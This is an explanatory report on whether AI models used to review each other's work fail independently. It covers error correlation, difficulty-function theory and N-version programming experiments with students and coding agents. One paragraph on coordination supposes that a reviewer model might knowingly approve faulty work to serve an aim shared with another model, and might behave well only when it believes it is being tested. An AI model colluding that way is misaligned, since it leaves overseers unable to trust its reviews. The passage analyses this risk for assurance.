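# Designing and certifying independence between AI models

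## What it means for two AI models to be independent

Two AI models are independent if an error by one of them on a given input makes an error by the other no more and no less likely. Independence matters because developers now often use one model to check another's work, such as a program, a report or an answer, and to approve it or object. Engineers have long protected aircraft and power plants in a similar way, by installing a second system that can do the job when the first one fails, but this gives no protection when both systems fail at once. Developers try to make two models independent by using different training data, teams, architectures or training objectives for each. It is harder to establish whether they have succeeded, because knowing that two models were developed differently is not enough to determine how they fail.

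In April 2026, GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to its coding agent. If a user picks one of Anthropic's Claude models to write the code, one of OpenAI's GPT models criticises the plan, the code and the tests. GitHub calls the GPT model an "independent reviewer" and says in *About the rubber duck agent* that a critic from another model family is "less likely to share the same blind spots". Microsoft's Researcher agent reverses the roles, with GPT drafting a report and Claude reviewing it. In GitHub's own test on hard coding problems, the reviewer closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. This is decent evidence that the review helps, but it doesn't show how often a bug gets past both models, which is what a user who relies on the review most needs to know.

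*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 read each solution, without running it, and submitted a final version. Of GPT-5.5's drafts, 33 failed the hidden tests. Claude repaired 26 of them and left 7 broken. The pair's joint failure rate, the share of inputs on which both models are wrong, was therefore 7 in 116, or 6%. It could have ranged from zero, if Claude had repaired every failed draft, to 33 in 116, if Claude had repaired none, even if it had looked capable on other work.

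A reviewer can also break correct work, and the joint failure rate does not count that damage. As the reviewer, Claude broke 5 working programs. When Xiang and colleagues swapped the roles, 10 of Claude's drafts failed and GPT-5.5 repaired 3, again leaving 7 tasks wrong. But GPT-5.5 also broke 13 working programs, so the pair did worse than Claude alone. A buyer therefore has to weigh the damage a reviewer does against the protection it gives, which the joint failure rate determines.

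### Separation and independence

Two models are separate when they are made differently, for example with different data, teams, architectures or objectives. Whether they are also independent depends on how they fail. Design diversity is the practice of deliberately building two systems for the same job in different ways, in the hope that this separation will make them independent.

In Xiang and colleagues' counts, the program that came out of Claude's review failed on 21% of the 33 tasks where GPT-5.5's draft had failed, and on 6% of the 83 tasks where the draft had worked. If the two models' failures were independent, these rates would be equal. In this small sample, their failures were correlated even though rival companies built the models.

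Much writing on the subject uses "independence" in both senses. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary by the software vendor Ansys for the international standard on the safety of vehicle electronics, gives the word two meanings in a single entry: the absence of dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement, or "organizational separation of the parties performing an action". A carmaker could meet the second meaning by moving one of the parties to another office. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) defines "model independence" as the use of a different model, typically from a different developer, which is a separation by the definitions above. The paper adds that this guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors.

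*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes the same problem in the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider. Monitoring systems built on different physical principles may all depend on the same equipment for dumping the beam. If that equipment fails, the variety among the monitoring systems gives no protection.

### From two error rates to a joint failure rate

Let p1 and p2 be the error rates of the two models on some set of inputs. If the models are independent, the joint failure rate is simply the product p1·p2. If they are not, the joint failure rate differs from the product by an amount that statisticians call the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the spread of each model's record of right and wrong, which for a yes-or-no record is √(p(1−p)), gives the error correlation, written ρ. It is zero for independent models and positive when they tend to fail together.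 Rearranged, the definition becomes a formula for the quantity of interest:

joint failure rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, state it for two models that judge the same false claims, but the algebra holds for any set of inputs and any definition of error. The two error rates also confine the answer, whatever ρ may be:

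max(0, p1+p2−1) ≤ joint failure rate ≤ min(p1, p2)

The upper limit holds because two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. The lower limit is usually zero and rises above zero only for poor models. If one errs on 70% of inputs and the other on 60%, the rates add up to 130%, so both must be wrong on at least 30% of inputs.

Take a model that errs on 10% of inputs and another that errs on 5%.

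| Error correlation ρ | Joint failure rate | Inputs out of 10,000 on which both are wrong | Share of the better model's errors that the other model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 50 | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | 246 | 51% |
| 0.69 (the most these error rates allow) | 5% | 500 | 0% |

The amount that this pair of models lets through can thus vary tenfold while their individual scores stay the same. Their correlation can reach only 0.69, not 1, because two models with different error rates cannot err on exactly the same items. A ρ of 0.3 is therefore already over two-fifths of the way to the worst case for this pair.

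A correlation of 0.3 multiplies the joint failure rate by five here, because rare failures seldom coincide when they are independent, and the correlation term is much larger than the joint rate expected under independence. With error rates of 40% and 30%, the same correlation raises the joint failure rate only from 12% to about 19%. A given correlation therefore removes more of the benefit of independence as models become more accurate.

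The formula also shows that lowering correlation may help little if the new model is less accurate. Suppose a developer replaces the model that errs on 5% of inputs with a less similar one that errs on 10%, and ρ falls by half, to 0.15. The joint failure rate is then 2.35%, hardly lower than before, and the new reviewer errs twice as often as the old one.

Positive correlation between models' failures makes a system less reliable only when one model is supposed to back up another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying systems made of several AI agents, distinguishes chains, where every component must work, from redundant designs. In a chain, fewer runs fail when the components' failures coincide, so multiplying their reliabilities gives a cautious estimate. In a redundant design, assuming independence overstates the system's reliability. A reviewer is a redundant component,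 so p1·p2 underestimates the chance that both models fail.

### Failing together and failing alike

Two models can both be wrong on an input and still give different answers. Whether that matters depends on how the check works.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) uses the term "common mode failures" for failures that share a cause and take the same form. One of its examples is a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors fail and their readings drift 20 °C apart, the system detects the fault and shuts down safely. If both fail but their readings stay less than 5 °C apart, the failure goes undetected, which is dangerous. In another example, the system compares the outputs of two processors at every cycle and misses only failures that match exactly. A looser comparison misses more kinds of joint failure. *Towards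 Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) likewise notes that the value of diverse channels depends on whether their simultaneous failures are identical.

When two models answer the same open question and a program compares the answers, different wrong answers produce a disagreement that someone can investigate. The joint failure rate therefore overstates the rate of undetected errors, which is the joint failure rate multiplied by the share of joint failures in which the answers match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses that share as its main measure. On one leaderboard, according to Song's account of the results, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. At a 60% match rate, the 2.5% joint failure rate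 in the table would mean that both models give the same wrong answer, with no warning, on 1.5% of inputs.

There is no such reduction when the second model only approves or rejects, because it can be wrong about a faulty draft in only one way, by approving it. The same holds for two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If both accept a false claim, they reach a false agreement, and the check does not flag the error.

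### Shared errors, copied errors and coordination

Two models can fail together because of a common cause, which is anything they share that can make both fail on the same input, such as a mistake that recurs across web pages in both sets of training data. ISO distinguishes these failures from cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail. An example of a cascading failure is a reviewer model that would have solved a problem correctly on its own but is misled by another model's faulty draft. Song describes an earlier pilot in which later-stage models could see earlier models' conclusions and merely confirmed them.

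Xiang and colleagues' reviewers also saw the drafts, so the 7 tasks that stayed wrong may include both kinds of error. To isolate shared error, an experimenter has to keep the models from seeing each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues do this by having each model judge the same fixed claims separately. Any excess overlap in errors then comes from what the models have in common, including the claims themselves, and not from one model influencing the other.

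In coordination, the reviewer recognises the fault but approves the work anyway because approval serves an aim that both models pursue. Neither model has made a mistake in the ordinary sense. A user who counts outcomes would still record a joint failure, and the formula would still fit the counts, but a ρ measured in testing would no longer predict anything about use. Models might coordinate only when they believe the stakes are real, or only with a partner they recognise, and behave well throughout a test. Error measurements rely on the assumption that a model tries as hard in testing as in use. A low measured ρ is therefore evidence about shared errors, and assurance against coordination needs other evidence, such as control over which messages can pass between the models.

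### All inputs, or inputs of equal difficulty

Two models can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose four-fifths of the inputs are easy and one-fifth are hard. The weaker model fails on 2.5% of the easy inputs and 40% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. The better model fails on 1.25% and 20%, or 5% overall. If the two models fail independently within each group, both fail on 0.03% of the easy inputs and 8% of the hard ones. The joint failure rate over all inputs is then 1.6%, more than three times the 0.5% that the overall failure rates would give under independence, and ρ is about 0.17.

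These models are independent among inputs of equal difficulty but dependent over all inputs, so calling them "independent" is ambiguous unless we specify which inputs we mean.

The distinction affects how people test for independence. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compare the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F1 of T tests and the other fails F2, the expected number is F1·F2/T, which is 5 for 1,000 tests with 100 and 50 failures. The pair in the example above would share about 16 failures, and the comparison would indicate a dependence that comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard tests. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline treats every test as equally likely to make a program fail. They analyse ordinary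 tests and edge cases separately to reduce the problem, though two groups capture differences in difficulty only coarsely.

Which version of independence matters depends on who is asking. A developer who wants to know whether separate training data achieved anything should compare the models' failures on inputs of equal difficulty, because some inputs will be hard whatever the training data. A user is affected by failures on all inputs, so they need the overall joint failure rate. That rate also depends on the share of inputs that are hard. If the share rises from a fifth to a half, the joint failure rate in the example rises from 1.6% to 4.0%, even though neither model has changed.

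### A claim that an assessor can judge

For ordinary software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diversity brings some gain in reliability, no agreement on how large the gain is, and great difficulty in working out how reliable any particular diverse system is. A certificate has to be about a particular system. It is a signed statement by an assessor that a stated claim holds for named model versions, uses and a period, and the assessor can only judge a claim that evidence could prove wrong. An invented example of such a claim might run as follows:

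> Model A, version 3.1, writes bug fixes for the company's own payment software, and model B, version 2.4, reviews them. The mix of bug fixes matches that of the past twelve months. A joint failure occurs when a fix fails the acceptance tests and model B approves it. The joint failure rate is at most 2%, with 95% confidence.

The versions come first because suppliers change them. In May, a month after launching Rubber Duck, GitHub (2026) announced that its reviewer for Claude sessions could now be GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.4, and that GPT sessions would get a Claude reviewer. The tool also picks the reviewer each time according to the model the user has selected. The name "GitHub's reviewer" therefore covers several pairs of models, each with its own joint failure rate. The range of inputs belongs in the claim because, as just explained, a different mix of inputs gives a different rate.

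Two honest assessors who define failure differently could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a web framework. They classed 55 of the patches as wrong, nearly all because they passed a benchmark's own tests but failed a stricter set. Every model, at every setting, accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. But for 32 of the 55, it is debatable whether the original bug report required the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Once Shen and colleagues excluded those 32, neither of their hypotheses about accuracy held for any of the models.

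A miss rate like this one must also be multiplied by the share of patches that are wrong before it can be used in the claim. Shen and colleagues count about a sixth of benchmark-passing Django patches as wrong under the stricter tests. If a reviewer accepts 45% of those, wrong patches get through on about 7.5% of tasks, far above the 2% in the invented claim.

Evaluators have to set the limit and the confidence level before they see the results. Shen and colleagues registered in advance that medium effort would count as good enough for the largest model if it accepted at most 15 percentage points more wrong patches than high effort did. The measured difference was 1.8 points, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was 10.8, so medium effort passed. It would have failed on the same data under a limit of 10 points, so someone choosing the limit afterwards could have produced either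 result.

The invented claim is deliberately written to set a ceiling on joint failures, without mentioning independence. Two models that err independently on 40% and 30% of inputs are both wrong on 12% of them. If two models err on 2% and 1% of inputs, and the worse model repeats every error of the better one, both are wrong on 1%. Only the dependent pair meets the 2% ceiling. A buyer may also care about independence itself, for example because the tolerable rate of joint failure is too low to measure directly and someone proposes to multiply the models' error rates instead. That buyer should ask for a second ceiling, on ρ, and for a statement of whether it applies to all inputs or to inputs of equal difficulty.

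An assessor could use public records to confirm in an afternoon that two models come from different companies. This would establish a separation between the models, but it would not narrow the range of possible joint failure rates. If one model errs on 10% of inputs and the other on 5%, both could still err together on anywhere from zero to 5% of inputs.

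## Why separately built systems still fail together

Two teams that never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a job are hard for almost anyone. In the 1980s, researchers turned this observation into a mathematical theory of programs that separate teams write to the same specification. The theory precisely defines "separately built" and predicts how often such programs should fail together.

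### The difficulty function

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that developers might write for a given specification. Nobody knows in advance which faults the program will contain, but a given way of working makes some faults more likely than others. The model also draws the input at random, weighted by how often each input occurs in use.

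The central quantity is θ(x), the share of programs in the population that fail on input x. If θ(x) is 0.3, a randomly drawn program has a 30% chance of failing on x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function. Its value depends on how people build the programs as well as on the input, so changing tools or methods can make some inputs easier and others harder.

Suppose that two teams work in complete isolation. The theory treats this as two separate draws from the population. On any particular input, one program's failure then has no bearing on the other's, and both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs, written E[θ²], while the average failure rate of a single program is E[θ]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

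joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate we would see if failures were independent. The second, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it cannot be negative. On average, isolated teams therefore achieve independence only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that 1% of inputs have a θ of 0.5 and the rest have a θ of zero. A single program fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, of inputs. In fact, both fail on 1% × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is a hundred times as many. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is about 0.5.

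The rate is so high because the first program fails only on hard inputs. Before either program runs, the second has a 0.5% chance of failing. If the first fails, the input must be hard, and the second program's chance of failing rises to 50%.

The factor of a hundred depends only on the fraction of inputs that are hard. If better methods cut θ on the hard inputs from 0.5 to 0.1, the joint failure rate drops to 0.01%, but that is still a hundred times the rate expected under independence. If the failures were confined to 0.1% of inputs, the factor would be a thousand. Improving both systems therefore doesn't necessarily bring them closer to independence, and moves them further from it if their remaining errors are concentrated on a few very hard inputs.

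Hard inputs can also come from the structure of the task. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* describes programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor in which one output was "true" if any of several conditions held. A program could get one condition wrong without affecting the output as long as another condition was true. Mistakes in two programs therefore showed up on the same inputs, those where all the other conditions were false. Bishop shows that even if the internal mistakes are independent, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, by a factor of roughly one divided by the probability that the correct output is "false".

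Adding more systems of the same kind helps less than it would if they failed independently. In the worked example, each extra program halves the rate at which all of them fail together, whereas under independence it would divide that rate by 200. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar illustration for programs that vote, using an invented distribution of difficulty and an average failure rate of 0.02%. Bringing the majority's failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs under that distribution, compared with five if they failed independently.

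### Two ways of building

Eckhardt and Lee's teams share a single difficulty function because they work in similar ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Method A then has a difficulty function θA and method B has θB. Both programs fail on input x with probability θA(x)·θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives:

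joint failure rate = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance now takes the place of the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. If those inputs tend to be easy under the other method, the covariance is negative, and the two systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each method in the worked example has its own set of hard inputs, which make up 1% of all inputs and have a θ of 0.5. The result depends on how much the two sets overlap.

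| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% | 100 times as high |
| 50% | 0.125% | 50 times as high |
| 10% | 0.025% | 10 times as high |
| 1% | 0.0025% | the same |
| 0% | 0% | no joint failures |

Even a 10% overlap between A's and B's hard inputs leaves the two systems far from independent. Independence here requires an overlap of 1%, which means that B's hard inputs are no more common among A's hard inputs than among other inputs. To get below 1%, B must be more reliable on A's hard inputs than it is elsewhere.

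A short argument shows why mixing methods is still a good bet. The average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives:

E[θA·θB] ≤ ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²])

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If a developer has no reason to expect one of those pairs to be better than the other, the mixed pair is at least as good a choice as either.

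The condition matters because a very different method can be much worse. Suppose that B fails on 60% of A's hard inputs and on 20% of the others. About 97% of B's failures then fall on inputs that A always gets right, yet a mixed pair fails together 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for two programs built with method A. Littlewood and colleagues warn of this trade-off and point out that the guarantee does not extend to majority votes among three programs, where mixing equally reliable methods can make the result worse.

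It is uncertain how often developers can achieve a negative covariance. In their review, Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between methods in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment, in which many programmers wrote the same program, and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the reviewers call "rather a contrived one". The calculation needed 13 programs built with one method and 29 with the other, more than any ordinary project would have. The reviewers see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

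### Forbidding contact and forcing differences

The simplest way to separate two AI models is to train the same architecture on the same data with different random seeds. The two runs share one difficulty function, as in Eckhardt and Lee's case, so the full variance term applies even though neither run affected the other.

Using different companies gives two difficulty functions, but their covariance may still be large. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that programmers with similar schooling and reference books may have the same "mental blind spots", even when they work in perfect isolation. In the theory, these blind spots appear as inputs that are hard for both teams. Two AI developers who train on much of the same web text are in a similar position. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across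 Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to choose the same wrong answers even when they come from different providers.

Some inputs appear to be hard for nearly every current model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 language models attempted 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all 67 would fail on less than 3%. The higher figure would make sense if θ, the probability that a randomly chosen model fails on a given problem, were close to 1 for a small cluster of problems. Adding another similar model would then hardly help. The evidence is limited, since with only 17 such problems the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail on a problem.

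Salako and Strigini extend the theory to teams that influence each other or are exposed to the same events. If a client brings forward a deadline, both teams have to rush, and both their systems become more likely to fail on every input. This adds a third term to the joint failure rate, in addition to the covariance between the difficulty functions. Preventing contact can remove the part of this term that comes from communication, but it does not change shared difficulty.

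Some contact between teams can reduce joint failures. When a project manager corrects an error in the specification, the correction removes a likely fault from both programs, although it may also spread one team's view of the problem to the other. Salako and Strigini recommend replacing a shared influence with two separate ones of the same kind where possible. For example, two teams that work in the same way could test their programs on separately generated test cases instead of a common set. They prove that this cannot raise the average joint failure rate. Dropping the tests altogether could raise it, because both programs would keep more of their faults.

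*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) distinguishes "random diversity", where independent teams develop their own versions, from "enforced diversity", where someone requires different algorithms or data structures. Under the theory, enforced diversity is the stronger approach if the required differences change which inputs are hard. A different architecture that has difficulty with the same inputs would leave the covariance as high as before.

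Bishop describes two reactor programs that had faults in similar functions. One fault always produced a wrong "1" and the other always produced a wrong "0", so the programs could never both be wrong at once. Two AI judges could complement each other in the same way if one erred only by approving bad work and the other only by rejecting good work, though the stricter judge would raise false alarms.

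It is less clear which AI models have usefully different difficulty functions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compares the failures of 12 language models on commonsense questions. The weaker open-weight models tended to fail on the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to every other model in its group. However, the study measures overlap as shared failures divided by the number of questions that either model fails. This ratio is low when one model makes far fewer errors than the other, so a low overlap may reflect a gap in accuracy rather than a different set of hard questions.

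People may differ from a language model more than another language model does. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple predictors, called probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity how hard a problem would be for it. When OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS used more reasoning, these estimates agreed less with how hard students found the same problems. This suggests a human reviewer could catch some errors that a second model would miss. But the probes also became less accurate as reasoning increased, which could explain part of the drop in agreement.

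### How well the theory fits trained models

The theory assumes that the mix of inputs stays fixed and that inputs arrive independently of one another. Neither assumption is safe for an AI agent, because each of its steps depends on the steps before it. Littlewood and colleagues discuss the same problem in control software and advise treating a long period of operation, such as an entire flight, as a single input. For an agent, the natural equivalent is a whole task. An attacker who searches for hard inputs violates the assumption of a fixed mix more seriously. In the original worked example, submitting only hard inputs would raise the joint failure rate from 0.25% to 25%.

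Retraining also changes where a model fails. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, researchers retrained a neural network that classifies computer communication sessions as harmless or as attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had classified correctly before. If a second model used alongside it had also failed on any of those sessions, the update would have created new joint failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

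Random draws describe some aspects of AI unusually well. A training run with a new seed is a draw from a population, and a developer of small models could repeat it many times to estimate θ. The theory also covers asking one model the same question twice, if its answers vary at random. The model's chance of failing on that question then replaces θ, and the developer can estimate it by asking repeatedly. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives how often both answers are wrong. A second attempt rarely helps on questions that the model almost always gets wrong.

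Frontier models from different companies are hardly independent draws from a large population, because there are only a few of them and their developers learn from one another. Nobody can train hundreds of frontier models to find out which inputs are hard for each company's methods.

Even a perfect estimate of θ would describe only the average pair of programs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may, by chance, never fail on the same input, even if they come from a population with constant difficulty. Other pairs may fail together every time. An assessor of two finished systems therefore needs the covariance between their failures, and can estimate it only from evidence about where those two systems fail.

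## Experiments on separately built programs, from 1986 to AI coding agents

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested N-version programming by having several programs built separately and running them all on the same inputs to see where they failed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, all the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method can't protect against a fault that makes most of the programs fail on the same input.

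### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported results for 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from one specification, which the researchers had corrected based on an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project. A program entered the study once it passed 200 random tests. Each program was tested on a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

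The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight failed.

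Some coincidences would occur by chance. Let pi be the failure rate of program i. If the programs fail independently, the probability P0 that none of them fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − pi). The probability that exactly one fails is:

P1 = P0 · Σ pi/(1 − pi)

Two or more programs therefore fail together with probability 1 − P0 − P1, or on about 126 inputs in a million at the measured failure rates. The actual count was ten times the expected one and about 100 standard deviations above it, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that these programs failed independently.

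Differences in difficulty between inputs could explain the whole excess, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Using programmers at two universities did not remove the effect. Every shared fault in the researchers' preliminary analysis occurred in programs from both.

### Shared mistakes and joint failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. The mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but two or more of the four failed on the same input only eight times.

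Different mistakes can also make programs fail together. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently unrelated errors that made programs fail on the same inputs, because some special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. They doubted that minor changes to how the students worked would have made much difference. So an assessor who compared only the faults in two programs could overestimate or underestimate how often they fail together.

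The experiment angered defenders of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They blamed the result on casual programming by students, too little testing and the small size of the programming problem. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In his group's experiment, teams had written six programs and removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

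In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted faults but published no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether its programs failed independently. They also pointed out that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams little room to differ. A separate NASA-led experiment, which one of the critics had worked on, had also found that programs did not fail independently. It used 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's.

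Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument because they had measurements of joint failure and their critics had none. But the critics were right that the way people develop programs can affect joint failure. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure greatly reduced coincident failures.

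More testing is a less certain remedy. After acceptance, further tests of the UCLA programs uncovered five faults, two of them identical. The sample is tiny, but it fits Knight and Leveson's 1986 suggestion that testing may catch faults peculiar to one program more easily than faults that programs share. People who write tests may overlook the same special cases as people who write programs.

### Voting without independence

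Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several diverse programs are still better than one excellent program, especially when failures are costly. The Knight–Leveson data partly support his argument. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that the average program failed on about 698 inputs in a million, and the average group of three voting programs on about 37. Voting reduced failures 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently, it would have reduced them more than 600-fold, judging by the failure counts of the individual programs.

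Even the 19-fold gain depends heavily on one bad program, which failed 9,656 times and accounted for half of all single-program failures. Without it, the gain drops to 11-fold.

Hatton's case also requires voting to remain worthwhile as programs improve. To simulate improvement, Littlewood and colleagues removed the least reliable programs from the Knight–Leveson data one at a time. The gain from voting fluctuated but tended to rise, reaching 47-fold after nine removals. In the NASA data, voting tended to help less when the programs were more reliable. The gain was only about twofold in the conditions where they were most reliable, and 12-fold and 64-fold in the two where they were least reliable. A developer could not have known in advance which pattern a new project would follow, and so would need to measure the dependence between programs to choose between three ordinary ones and one very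 good one.

With only 20 or 27 programs, one unusual program can change the result. Much larger collections became available through Online Judge, a website that checks programs people submit as solutions to published problems. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) describes a collection of more than 2.5 million submitted programs. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) examined 36,123 such programs for one specification and then 89,402 for 60 specifications. Pairing programs written in different languages reduced joint failures only slightly.

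### The same experiment with AI programmers

Writing every program several times was too expensive for most projects. Language models have made it cheap, and researchers have returned to the question (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined 23 models, each running in one of five coding tools, with three languages (Python, Rust and Pascal), and each of the 69 combinations produced one attempt at the 1986 specification. Forty-eight programs passed 200 tests, and the researchers ran only those on a million random inputs.

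Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs; if failures were independent, the expected number would be 115.36. Most of these joint failures came from the same geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so the programs wrongly concluded that the points did not fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

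Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures well, where the specification was unclear about how to compare two angles. The circle error looks more like an ordinary mistake on a hard part of the task, since the specification was clear on that point and most of the programs handled it correctly.

Within each language taken separately, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. This is 17 times the number expected by chance for Python and 155 times for Pascal, but the ratio for all 48 programs is only 3.7. The ratio is lower because adding programs raises the number of coincidences expected by chance, while the number of shared failures hardly rises above 419. It does not show that mixing languages brought the programs closer to independence.

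The researchers also formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 48 | 17,296 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures in a million inputs | 10,469 | 419 |
| Mean failures in a million inputs | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Mean without the program that failed most | about 173 | about 123 |

As in 1986, one program has a large effect on the average. Voting removes two-thirds of the failures when that program is included, but only 29% when it is left out (last row of the table, calculated from the published counts). The program failed 10,469 times, which is 56% of all the single-program failures, and any two sound partners could outvote it.

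Most of the remaining failures come from the shared block. The published counts fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on all 419 inputs. Voting is good at removing errors that only one program makes, but 5,406 of the possible groups of three, or 31%, would contain at least two of those 18 programs, and their shared wrong answer would win the vote on every input in the block.

No program from OpenAI's coding tool Codex failed on any input, so a pair containing one would have had no joint failures, regardless of where the other program came from.

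As in 1986, shared difficulty could explain the excess. If each program had independently had a three-in-eight chance of containing the circle error, a block like this one would have appeared without any other connection between the models. The test cannot distinguish a difficult question from a habit the models learned from the same training data.

### Many problems instead of one

A month later, Nogueira and colleagues published a study with a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, in five languages and with three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic checks and formed voting groups of three and five from the rest. They then divided the improvement from voting by the improvement expected if the same programs had failed independently.

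Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The groups realised 43% and 44% of the gain that independence would have given. For groups of three, the figure depended on what the programs had in common:

| What varies | Share of the independent gain if all three are the same | Share if at least two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
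| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. With five programs from a single model, the figure fell to 24%. The choice of models also mattered. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, realised 59% of the independent gain in groups of three. A user who wanted correct programs would still have done better with GPT-OSS alone, which scored 0.98, than with any combination. The most reliable combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97.

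The models also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues scored the overlap in failures by how many standard deviations it was above the overlap expected by chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. But this score grows with the number of tests even if the error correlation stays the same. Each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, which alone would raise the score by nearly half, so the correlation probably rose much less than the score did.

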